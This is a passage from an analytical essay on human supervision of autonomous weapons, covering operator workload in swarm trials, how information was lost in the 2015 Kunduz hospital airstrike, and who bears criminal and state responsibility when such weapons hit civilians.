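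If a second reviewer shares the queue and each still averages 15 seconds per request, the average wait falls from 45 seconds to about 2.5, and the two decide 57 per cent of requests in time. They miss the rest mainly because some reviews take longer than 15 seconds. Adding more reviewers wouldn't make those reviews faster, and it would require the extra staff that armies were hoping to avoid.

### What the swarm trials measured

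The best evidence on very large groups comes from the final exercise of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) swarm programme, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their operator wore a virtual-reality headset and sent small ground vehicles and drones through a mock town to gather information and find a high-value target. On one day the operator had 91 real and 30 simulated vehicles and deployed 103 of them.

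Two operators took turns, wearing sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Software used these readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. It classed only about 3 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, and these were concentrated in the hardest periods. Overload rose to 16 per cent while important visitors watched and the operator tried to get every vehicle moving at once. The longest spell of overload lasted more than four minutes, during a communications failure.

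The workload figures may be too low. Watching is a large part of the job, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of a person supervising a single drone. Both operators had also helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a corporal with a few weeks' training might find the same task much harder.

For weapons, the choice of targets is the bigger limitation. DARPA represented enemies, non-combatants and explosives with printed tags resembling QR codes. The robots' cameras read each tag and the software looked up what it stood for, so nobody had to decide whether a man carrying something was a fighter. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles were often out of contact. Even an operator with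 plenty of time would therefore have had little to check a target against. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the operator's workload.

The operators had the most trouble choosing individual vehicles. One described feeling "red lined" when told to pick out only simulated drones from a mixed group, because a mistake could have launched a real one near the safety crew. The same operator recalled "flying blind" when giving orders based on displayed positions that were at least half a minute out of date.

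The number of drones per operator varies widely in more recent trials. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a military university's test and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). In an American demonstration in Florida that month, one operator commanded three FPV drones carrying live explosives. The drones followed a leader drone and blew up inflatable tanks almost simultaneously, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A defence official wouldn't say whether the drones had used AI.

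Several armies intend to give such systems to ordinary troops:

- Sweden has unveiled a swarm to accompany ground forces. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures back to operators.
- Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets by themselves in English woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). One of the operators was a lance corporal.
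- The US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany with coordinated drone strikes, which will help it decide how to organise future units, reports Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*.
- The Pentagon is developing software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement.

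RUSI cautions that most of what armies call swarms today are single operators controlling many machines, and that Ukraine hasn't used swarms on any meaningful scale. The demonstrations show that one person can launch and coordinate a group, but they used inflatable tanks in an empty field, so they don't show whether that person would notice a bus among the tanks.

### Long, quiet watches

Operators can also fail because they have too little to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An operator who watches an autonomous weapon has a similar job, and some weapons, such as the newer Harpy, can stay in the air for much longer than two hours.

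Cummings and Mitchell found signs of lost attention even in a short simulation. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This is on-the-loop supervision with a fairly generous time limit. Participants still failed to notice some problems, and the resulting waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes and ran several times faster than real time, so they did not test the effect of boredom on a long watch, where attention would probably be worse.

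Giving operators something to do in quiet periods can backfire. Another version of the software warned participants of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. The participants spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the drones and had longer queues as a result.

The DARPA exercise provides little evidence about boredom, because the software never classed an operator as having too little to do. It does suggest that busy operators tire quickly. During the two-hour session in front of visitors, the operator's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 on a 100-point scale.

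In a real operation the same person may face both problems. An eight-hour watch might bring 60 requests for approval, each needing 15 seconds. The operator would be busy for 15 minutes, about 3 per cent of the watch, and a planner might conclude that one person could handle many more weapons. But if 20 of those requests arrive within two minutes, they need five minutes of work. The last request waits about three minutes, and the operator has to deal with the burst after hours of seeing nothing.

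### Does commanding a group preserve judgement?

Past predictions of the limit have been too low. RUSI cites a 2007 study that concluded one person could reliably control at most five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, but says that 100 is possible today. Better autonomy lengthens neglect time. If the drone in the first example could fly alone for ten minutes instead of two, the fan-out would rise from 7 to 31. Grouped commands also raise the limit, because an order to ten drones takes one interaction instead of ten. DARPA's operators could tell the system to survey a building and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby, which is largely why they could manage so many.

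In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that this changes what people should be asked to do. As robots become more autonomous, they say, the human role moves from control to command. They think the idea of meaningful human control is based on a kind of micromanagement. They prefer to build on mission command, in which a superior sets the purpose and limits and trusts subordinates to work out the rest, including when to fire.

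Whether a grouped command preserves judgement about each attack depends on what is in the group. If an operator studies one tank and sends five drones to destroy it, the operator makes one judgement about one target, and the number of drones hardly matters. If the operator instead tells the five drones to attack any tank they find in a wood, the operator has judged only the wood and the type of target. That order takes no longer to give, but it may lead to five attacks on things the operator has never seen.

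In Ukraine, one operator can deliver supplies with a group of drones by controlling only the last stage of each flight. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes for the whole group, and the drones fly there by themselves. The operator then switches between them and flies each one by hand for the final minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. An attack unit could work the same way, with a person looking at every target. But if the last stage took three minutes per drone, the operator could complete at most 20 attacks an hour, however many drones were in the air.

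Grouped displays can also hide what an operator needs to see. A symbol for "ten drones attacking" is easier to follow than ten video feeds, but an operator can't spot a child by looking at it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, points out that software filters, combines and scores information before it reaches the operator. Longo warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree.

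Hepworth and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that they would simply remove people, which is that commanders have always delegated. But a sergeant who finds a school beside the target can work out that the commander wouldn't want the attack to go ahead, and software can't yet do that reliably. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Until software can make such judgements reliably, much of the work that grouped commands save is looking at each target.

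To measure how much supervision worsens as an operator takes on more drones, an army could hide civilian vehicles among the targets in a trial and count how many the operator catches. The DARPA exercise measured its operators' workload, but an operator with a comfortable workload can still miss every civilian vehicle.

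## What can commanders see of what their operators and weapons do?

Commanders are rarely with the operator, so their knowledge of an attack comes from the mission plan, the radio link and what people report afterwards.

Before launch, the commander can know the search area, the permitted target types, the time limit, who the operator is and how the software performed in tests, but not what will be in the area when the weapon arrives. During the mission, the commander may have the drone's video, its position and the operator's reports, if the link works. Afterwards, the commander can draw on the operator's account, any recording that survives and whatever someone finds at the site.

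### How information gets lost

The simplest reason commanders lose information is that a communications link is cut. After the reported test near Bakhmut, for example, Ukrainian forces had to send piloted drones to find out what the autonomous ones had hit.

Speed can also keep commanders uninformed, even when the link works. An FPV pilot who finds and hits a target within seconds has no time to tell anyone first. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that autonomous cyber weapons, too, may act so fast that the commander gets no warning before the harm occurs. This affects a commander's criminal liability, which depends partly on what they knew or should have known.

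Commanders also lose sight of decisions they delegate. An article in The Cove warns that if no procedure sets out who authorises FPV attacks and how to record it, accountability falls on the pilot, usually the most junior person involved and the one with the least legal training. A reader commented that drone video fed into Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, gives commanders a chance to exercise control. That's a fair point, but video of a strike doesn't show who approved it.

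Doubt tends to disappear as reports move up the chain of command. Suppose the software gives a 70 per cent chance that a truck is a rocket launcher. The operator reports a rocket launcher, and a staff officer adds one to the day's total. Nobody has lied, but the commander can no longer see that the identification was uncertain.

A commander may have complete video and still not know why the software chose a target. The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Deveraux calls this requirement ambitious given how machine learning works, and thinks the policy may have to shift towards audits after the event.

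Information also gets lost between headquarters and operators. Headquarters usually keeps most of the intelligence and the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. An operator without the list may attack a building that headquarters staff know is a hospital.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The AC-130U circles its target and fires from the side. It had a human crew and no autonomous weapons. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the attack from the aircraft's recordings, tracking data and interviews.

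The hospital had been on the American no-strike list for almost a year. When the Taliban captured the city in late September, MSF sent its coordinates again, and at least 35 people in the American chain of command received them by email. The air headquarters also emailed them to the gunship, but it had taken off 69 minutes early without its usual briefing, and its data link failed on the way. The crew didn't receive the email before the attack, and nobody at headquarters confirmed receipt or tried another channel.

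The American ground commander believed the Taliban held an Afghan intelligence compound that Afghan troops were planning to raid. His radio controller gave the gunship the coordinates. The aircraft had moved away to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate. The coordinates led the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a likely compound nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away.

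When the gunship later moved back over the city, the same coordinates brought a sensor onto the correct compound. The crew noticed the mismatch and asked for a description. The controller passed on the Afghans' description of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. This fitted the hospital better, so the crew returned to it.

Neither the ground commander nor the controller could see the target. But the controller referred to the compound "that your sensor is on right now", which suggested to the crew that he could see it. The crew had doubts but discussed them only over the aircraft's intercom, where one of them complained that the controller was "being very vague". They reported nine men in the compound, but never said that the men were just walking around or sleeping.

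| Time | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| About 01:00 | The crew started watching the hospital | Only the crew knew the target's true coordinates |
| 02:07 | The crew radioed the coordinates to the air headquarters | Nobody there plotted them on a map |
| 02:08 | The gunship opened fire | The crew and the ground commander thought it was the Taliban-held compound |
| 02:19 | MSF began telephoning American officials | Headquarters knew that someone was attacking the hospital |
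| About 02:30 | The special operations headquarters asked the gunship about its target | It did not order a ceasefire |
| 02:33 | An officer there matched the coordinates to the hospital | Headquarters knew that the gunship was responsible |
| 02:38 | The ground commander had the attack stopped | The gunship had fired 211 rounds |

Headquarters asked the gunship crew whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre to the south of the target. The crew answered that all of it was landing in and around a T-shaped building. Although headquarters knew where the hospital was, it took several more minutes for anyone to connect that location with the building the crew had described.

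The special operations headquarters also had a Predator drone over the city, but it was watching a prison in southern Kunduz because staff had misunderstood where the Afghan troops were going. Any headquarters that had seen what the gunship's crew saw would have had 68 minutes to recognise the hospital, and investigators were reasonably certain that someone on its staff could have done so.

The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

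An autonomous weapon might have made the same mistake faster. The crew at least asked about the field, the gate, the building and the rules of engagement, whereas software programmed to find a walled compound near those coordinates could have selected the hospital without any such questions. But software carrying the no-strike list could have blocked an attack on the hospital however confident the ground commander was.

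### What followed

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American operations in the region, said investigators had identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Boards also reviewed whether three of the crew should keep their flight certification (CENTCOM, 2016). According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. They didn't consider the attack a war crime, although some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict.

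The practical changes dealt with the loss of information more directly. Ground crews now load the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so the crew still has it if the data link fails. The force in Afghanistan retrained more than 9,000 people in the rules on using force, and gave MSF direct contact details for the American command centre.

The three generals who led the investigation came from outside Afghanistan, but they reported to General John Campbell, who commanded the force they were investigating. He approved their specific findings about the strike and rejected several general ones as unrelated to its direct cause. MSF could not read the report until the military published it, almost seven months after the attack. The military had given the charity a two-hour verbal briefing the day before.

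### What to record

The Kunduz recordings gave investigators much of their reason to doubt the ground commander's account. He said he had believed that the Afghan convoy was near the target and pinned down by enemy fire, but tracking data and the gunship's video showed that it was about nine kilometres away and that nobody was shooting at it.

Even with a recording, reviewers have to ask the right question. Within hours of the attack, an officer in the air chain of command reviewed the gunship's recording with a lawyer and concluded that the strike had followed procedure. He was right in a narrow sense, because the crew had asked for confirmation of the target and received permission to fire. The investigators also asked whether anyone in the compound had posed a threat, and found no sign that anyone had.

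To reconstruct an attack, investigators would need rather more than the target-selection records that the Senate's draft defence bill calls for:

- From before launch: the order and who gave it, the search area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the software version, and the date of the no-strike list on board.
- From the operator's station: what the screen displayed, each command and its time, and any loss of the link.
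- From the weapon: its position, the images around each choice of target, how the software labelled them and with what confidence, and which other objects it passed over.

With the software version and the images, engineers can rerun the software to see whether it picks the same target. They can also edit an image, for example by removing a ladder from the roof of a van, and see whether the choice changes. These tests can show what the software was responding to, which partly makes up for the fact that the software gives no reasons for its choices. They can't settle whether the attack was lawful, because that also depends on what the people who launched the weapon knew.

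### Who reviews the records, and how soon?

After Kunduz, Campbell endorsed a recommendation that headquarters review every strike on a building and share the lessons across all commands. An army that flies thousands of attack drones a week can't do that for every strike, so it would have to choose which strikes to review.

Random checks find few rare errors. If 20 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and reviewers examine 50 strikes at random, they will find one bad strike on average, and more than a third of the time they will find none. Reviewers would do better to start with strikes where the link failed, the operator reported doubts, the software had low confidence or someone alleged civilian harm, and to add a random sample to catch errors without these warning signs. Reviews of autonomous weapons should also be quick, ideally before the next launch, because every weapon with the same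 software may have the same fault.

Some reviewers should come from outside the armed forces. For autonomous cyber weapons, Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising their use. The committee could then question the officials who had reviewed the weapon in a closed session, since it is harder for officials to fake consistent answers to follow-up questions than to write a falsely reassuring letter. Of the oversight bodies Malik and colleagues examined in six democracies, at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today. Notification could work when a government first approves a new weapon or a new autonomous mode, but it would make no sense for every drone launch.

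Deveraux recommends formal procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks, and a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety. The reports would go to everyone who develops the weapons, trains people on them or uses them. The Patriot's identification system had already performed badly in training, and with such a database someone might have fixed it before the 2003 shootings.

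A database depends on people admitting mistakes. American military aviation keeps safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones so that witnesses can speak freely in the safety investigations. An army that copied the database without this separation would probably hear little from operators, because they would be reporting themselves.

### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

The Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen and her colleagues, among them Filippo Santoni de Sio, designed a framework in 2021 for finding where oversight of an autonomous weapon is missing. It divides oversight into three periods (before, during and after use) and three layers. The technical layer is the weapon itself, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions above them. This produces nine boxes, shown here with an example in each:

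| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Test the software | Log what it selects | Rerun it on the recorded images |
| Socio-technical | Train the operator | The operator watches and intervenes | Debrief the operator |
| Governance | Review the weapon's legality and set the rules | Someone above the unit monitors the attack | Investigate and hold people to account |

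Verdiesen and her colleagues identified governance during use as a critical gap, because often no institution monitors or authorises what the weapon does in real time. Governance during use also failed in the Kunduz airstrike, although the aircraft had a crew.

They also proposed Glassbox, a companion method for software whose inner workings nobody can see. People first turn values into checkable rules, then compare the weapon's inputs and outputs with those rules. A rule such as "Stay outside the town" is easy to check against a position log, but "Do not cause excessive civilian harm" is hard to check because what counts as excessive depends on the military value of the attack.

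In his Radboud University master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) examined how the framework would fit the Dutch army. He analysed three policy documents and interviewed eleven people, including operational commanders, legal advisers, AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. He found three weak points: thorough legal reviews before use may not be feasible, weapons can't reliably make the legal judgements that targeting requires, and accountability erodes in reviews after use.

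Schipper seems right to conclude that the framework is good at locating gaps but doesn't show how to fill them. For instance, the table shows that someone should monitor an attack, but not whether that person may stop it. His evidence is limited because the army was still working out its policy in spring 2025, so his interviewees mostly described difficulties they expected. One said that the army would not buy or use a weapon whose makers couldn't clearly show that its choices were explainable or traceable. If Deveraux is right about machine learning, the Dutch may have to rely mainly on traceability or do without some weapons.

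### Would commanders interfere too much?

If headquarters gets a better view, senior officers may use it to micromanage. A general with live video from a corporal's drone may start giving the corporal instructions, and the corporal may start waiting for them. Deveraux warns that if only the most senior officials could release autonomous weapons, a tactical tool would become a strategic weapon that units rarely get to use. The Cove prefers to have a separate observer authorise attacks, but accepts that this is slower and needs reliable communications.

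In Kunduz the problem was closer to the opposite. The investigators criticised the "hands-off" approach of leaders and staff, who left an exhausted team to run a four-day battle that they had planned as a 24-hour mission. A better view alone might not have been enough, because even after MSF had called, the special operations headquarters asked the gunship's crew questions instead of telling them to stop.

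It would help to let a duty officer pause an attack but not choose its targets or tactics, because the officer can then prevent a disaster without taking over the mission. A pause does very little harm when a gunship is circling a building that poses no threat, but it could get soldiers killed when they are under fire. An exception for self-defence may therefore be sensible, but the ground commander in Kunduz invoked self-defence, so headquarters would need a way to check such a claim, such as the tracking data that put the convoy nine kilometres away.

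The objection is much weaker against recording and later review, which don't slow an attack. They take staff time, and an operator who expects hostile reviewers may become too cautious, but neither problem seems serious enough to justify keeping no record.

### When the weapon destroys its own records

Many small attack drones explode on impact, which destroys any memory on board. A crash-proof recorder would add weight and cost to a drone that The Cove prices at about $400. The enemy might also find and read a surviving recorder, as Ukrainian experts did with the unencrypted computer from the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would prevent the enemy from reading the data, but outside investigators would then need the cooperation of the army that launched the drone.

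A drone with a working link can send a few still images and its choice of target just before impact, which takes far less data than live video. According to Deveraux, an American autonomous weapon that can't complete its mission within its limits, and can't reach an operator for new instructions, must return to base or destroy itself. Self-destruction may be safer, but it also erases the log of a mission that has gone wrong.

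The records from before launch do survive, and they can prove what the commander ordered and which software the drone carried, but not what its sensors detected or why it attacked. A second drone could film the attack, but jamming that cuts the first drone's radio link will often cut the second's too, unless the second drone is connected by a fibre-optic cable.

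## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong people?

Good records can show what happened in an attack, but someone still has to decide who should answer for it. Suppose a captain approves a stretch of farmland, two kilometres by three, in which six autonomous drones may attack military trucks for an hour. A sergeant launches the drones, watches them on a screen and can recall any of them with a button. The captain has ordered a setting that lets the drones carry on if they lose their link. After forty minutes, jamming cuts the link. A few minutes later, one drone's software labels an ambulance with a red cross on its roof as a military truck, and the drone dives into it, killing the driver, a medic and a patient.

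No court seems to have judged a case in which an autonomous weapon hit the wrong people. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems. Lawyers therefore have to apply rules that governments wrote with human soldiers in mind.

### The sergeant

The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or against medical vehicles that display the red cross. Prosecutors must normally prove both intent and knowledge. Article 30 of the statute, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, defines them as follows:

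- A person intends their conduct if they mean to engage in it.
- A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events".
- A person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

The sergeant meant to launch the drones, but didn't mean to kill medics and didn't know that the vehicle was an ambulance. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, so on these facts the sergeant has not committed a war crime. The same defence applies to a soldier who fires at an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank.

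Suppose that the link still works, and the sergeant recognises the ambulance on the screen but does nothing. This case is difficult because, as Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the treaties describe these crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general clause to this effect because its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

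The sergeant's duty would probably come from the obligation to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The sergeant must also have been able to suspend the attack. If the link failed before the drone turned towards the ambulance, the sergeant could do nothing. If the drone turned ten seconds earlier, while the link still worked and the sergeant was checking the other five drones, the sergeant could have stopped it but did not know about the ambulance, and a court would probably not find intent.

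A reckless sergeant is more likely than a malicious one. This sergeant has heard that the software sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks, knows that ambulances use the road through the area, and launches the weapon anyway, hoping it won't hit one. Bo notes that lawyers have read the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I as including recklessness. In the Katanga case, however, ICC judges declined to extend liability to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). The sergeant might therefore be guilty under a national law modelled on the protocol but not at the ICC.

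The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, notes that even if recklessness were enough for a conviction, operators would not meet that lower standard in most situations. It attributes this to the way autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide. A person is reckless only if they are aware of the risk. An operator with strong automation bias isn't aware of it, so the operators who check the least may be the hardest to convict.

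Perhaps the real fault was sending drones that couldn't tell ambulances from trucks into an area that contained both. That could make the attack indiscriminate, which humanitarian law forbids. But neither treaty makes an indiscriminate attack a war crime in itself. International judges have instead treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo thinks the two differ, because someone who attacks indiscriminately usually takes a risk with civilians rather than aiming at them. A prosecutor who charged the drone strike as an attack on civilians would therefore still face the dispute over recklessness.

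The ICC would probably not hear the case anyway, since it concentrates on war crimes that form part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale pattern. The sergeant would face the army's own investigators and perhaps a court martial. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's guide *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026), states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces, however long ago, and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects.

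### The captain's order

Suppose a captain orders drones to attack military trucks and they hit ambulances. To convict the captain of ordering a war crime under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the prosecution would have to show that the captain meant the drones to hit ambulances or was aware that they would.

Awareness is hard to apply to a weapon with a known error rate. Suppose tests have shown that one mission in a hundred hits a vehicle that isn't military. The captain reasonably expects each day's mission to go well, but is practically certain that the drones will hit a wrong vehicle at some point, because the chance of at least one wrong strike over 300 missions is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

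If judges counted that as awareness, they would also have to convict most artillery commanders, who know that some shells will go astray. The law deals with foreseen harm to civilians mainly through proportionality. Under the Rome Statute, a conviction for a disproportionate attack requires knowledge that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage. Three deaths that the captain thought very unlikely would rarely meet that test.

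### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of a crime that they neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

- forces under their effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction,
- the crime resulted from their failure to control those forces properly,
- they knew that the crime was under way or about to happen, or should have known this in the circumstances, and
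- they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress it, or to report it to the competent authorities.

Suppose the sergeant has lost friends in the war and deliberately changes the target settings so that the drones attack ambulances. The captain has effective control over the sergeant, because the captain can give the sergeant orders and see that they are obeyed. The captain lost control of the drones when the link failed, but Article 28 requires control over forces, not equipment. If the captain hears the sergeant boasting about the plan and does nothing, the captain is guilty too.

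The captain couldn't put this right by having the sergeant arrested the next day. A ruling in the Case Matrix Network's collection of international case law holds that a commander who knew of a coming crime "cannot make up for his failure to act by punishing the subordinates afterwards".

In the original case, though, the doctrine doesn't apply because no subordinate committed a crime. The sergeant lacked the necessary intent, and the drone can't commit a crime because it has no mental state of the kind criminal law requires, as Human Rights Watch (2015) argued. The captain therefore has no crime to prevent or punish, however carelessly they planned the mission.

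A captain who knew about the software fault and hid it from the sergeant would, perversely, weaken the command responsibility case against themselves by making the sergeant more clearly innocent. Prosecutors could instead use Article 25, which covers committing a crime through another person, even one who isn't criminally responsible. But that also requires intent, which a captain who merely took a risk with the fault would probably lack.

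Some military lawyers are more optimistic. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to take the measures needed to prevent an autonomous weapon's wrongful attack. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, calls worries about an accountability gap "overblown". West holds a commander liable if "a war crime ensues" and the commander did not reasonably understand the weapon, authorised it unlawfully or for an unintended use, or failed in their duties when something went wrong.

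That condition matters a lot because a weapon can kill civilians without anyone committing a war crime. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro, whom Bo cites, titled an article on the subject *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Miller and West describe well what a responsible commander should do, but their account is too optimistic about what a prosecutor could prove under Article 28. States could fix much of this problem by making it a crime in national law to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, even if no subordinate has committed an offence.

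### Can a commander escape by not knowing?

If the captain of the sergeant who hunts ambulances never reads the mission logs, the captain could still be liable under Article 28, because a commander should have known what was in them. The ICRC likewise warns that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can be liable. It adds that this isn't strict liability, so the prosecution must still prove what they knew or should have known.

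The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test, which was whether the commander "had reason to know". Malik and colleagues explain that its appeal judges rejected negligence as a basis for guilt in the Blaškić case. The commander must have had information available that gave notice of crimes, and "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Unread logs on the captain's desk might count as available information, but if the unit kept no logs, there might be nothing to give notice. Article 28 is better in this respect, because under the tribunal's test an army could protect its commanders by keeping poor records.

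A commander who honestly didn't know that an autonomous weapon could fail in a particular way has a good defence the first time it does. Miller compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that strays because of an unexpected fault and hits a civilian building. Neither the pilot nor the commander had reason to expect the fault, so the strike probably isn't a violation. But the commander must then find out what happened. A captain who learns of the ambulance and sends the same drones out the next morning can't claim that a repeat of the error was unforeseeable. Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army whom Miller interviewed, said, "It all comes down to whether the commander’s confidence in the system is reasonable."

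It is fairer to say that the excuse of unforeseeable error gets weaker with each incident than to conclude, as Miller does, that a truly unforeseeable error can happen only once. A software update may fix one fault and introduce another, so an army that updates its drones every week may have many "first" errors. The captain of the next battalion also won't know about the ambulance unless someone passes the news on. Senior officers lose the excuse sooner than captains because they see reports from many units.

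### Military discipline

Armies can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. In American military law, for instance, dereliction of duty is an offence, and negligence can be enough to convict. A sergeant who was watching a film instead of monitoring the drones could face that charge without having meant to hurt anyone.

The captain might face it too, for the setting that let the drones continue without a link. Miller argues that if a mission needs human supervision to be lawful, the commander should set the weapon to stop attacking once the link fails. The Pentagon's directive requires something similar of semi-autonomous weapons, which must not select new targets on their own when they lose communications. The setting may have been reasonable if the captain had good reason to think that no ambulances would enter the area, but it looks negligent if a field hospital stood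 at the end of the road.

Superiors can also remove an officer without proving any offence. Filler's 2026 book chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

Military discipline is therefore much more likely than a war crimes trial, as it was after the Kunduz airstrike. It is faster, and it can punish people who prepared carelessly. But the army judges its own members, often in private, so the families of the dead may never learn who did what, and the penalties may seem trivial for three deaths.

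### The developers

The engineers who trained the software may have made the decisive mistake, perhaps by using too few pictures of ambulances, but they are even harder to prosecute. The ICC tries only individuals, so it can't convict their company. It can convict an engineer of aiding a war crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a careless engineer has no such purpose.

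Bo adds that a long time may pass between the engineers' work and the attack, and other people make choices in between. Testers accept the software, officials buy it and a captain decides where to use it. If nobody can work out why the software targeted the ambulance, a court may not be able to establish who caused the deaths.

Lawsuits for damages don't require criminal intent, and a post on Rethinking SLIC suggests suing the manufacturer for negligence. But victims of war face other obstacles. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that "You don't really have liability in war." In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier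 disclosed the dangers it knew about. The families of people killed by a faulty drone might therefore get no compensation, even if the army recovers its money from the supplier.

### The state

The strike is much easier to connect to the state than to any one person. Armed forces are an organ of the state, so international law attributes their conduct to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Nobody needs to establish whether the sergeant, the captain or an engineer was at fault. A state that has broken its obligations must stop the violation, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate and make full reparation.

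But a state is responsible only if it broke an obligation. If everyone took all feasible precautions, its army can argue that hitting an ambulance was a tragic but lawful mistake. West draws on the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, who distinguishes malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. No person is at fault in either case. But West argues that the risk of error is inherent in autonomous weapons, so states that want the benefits must accept responsibility when the weapons carry out indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks. This principle is sensible, but a single misidentification might be neither indiscriminate nor disproportionate.

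Enforcement is weak even after a clear violation. As Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts*, international law gives injured civilians no individual remedy. Their government may bring a claim, but it may be unable or unwilling to do so.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would leave some deaths for which nobody could fairly be blamed. The argument, which Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, sets out in order to reject it, runs roughly as follows:

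1. War can be just only if someone can properly be held responsible for wrongful killing.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon acts on its own choices, which its makers and users can't fully predict or control.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame the engineers or the commander for those choices.
4. The weapon can't be held responsible either, since it makes no sense to blame or punish a machine.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

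Sparrow had in mind future machines with something like beliefs and values. The captain's drones match pictures to a list of vehicles, so it is odd to say that they have goals of their own that shield the captain from blame. Schieman, who regards such weapons as sophisticated tools, replies that responsibility for killing in war has always been shared, even when a human soldier does it, because soldiers act under orders and for their political community.

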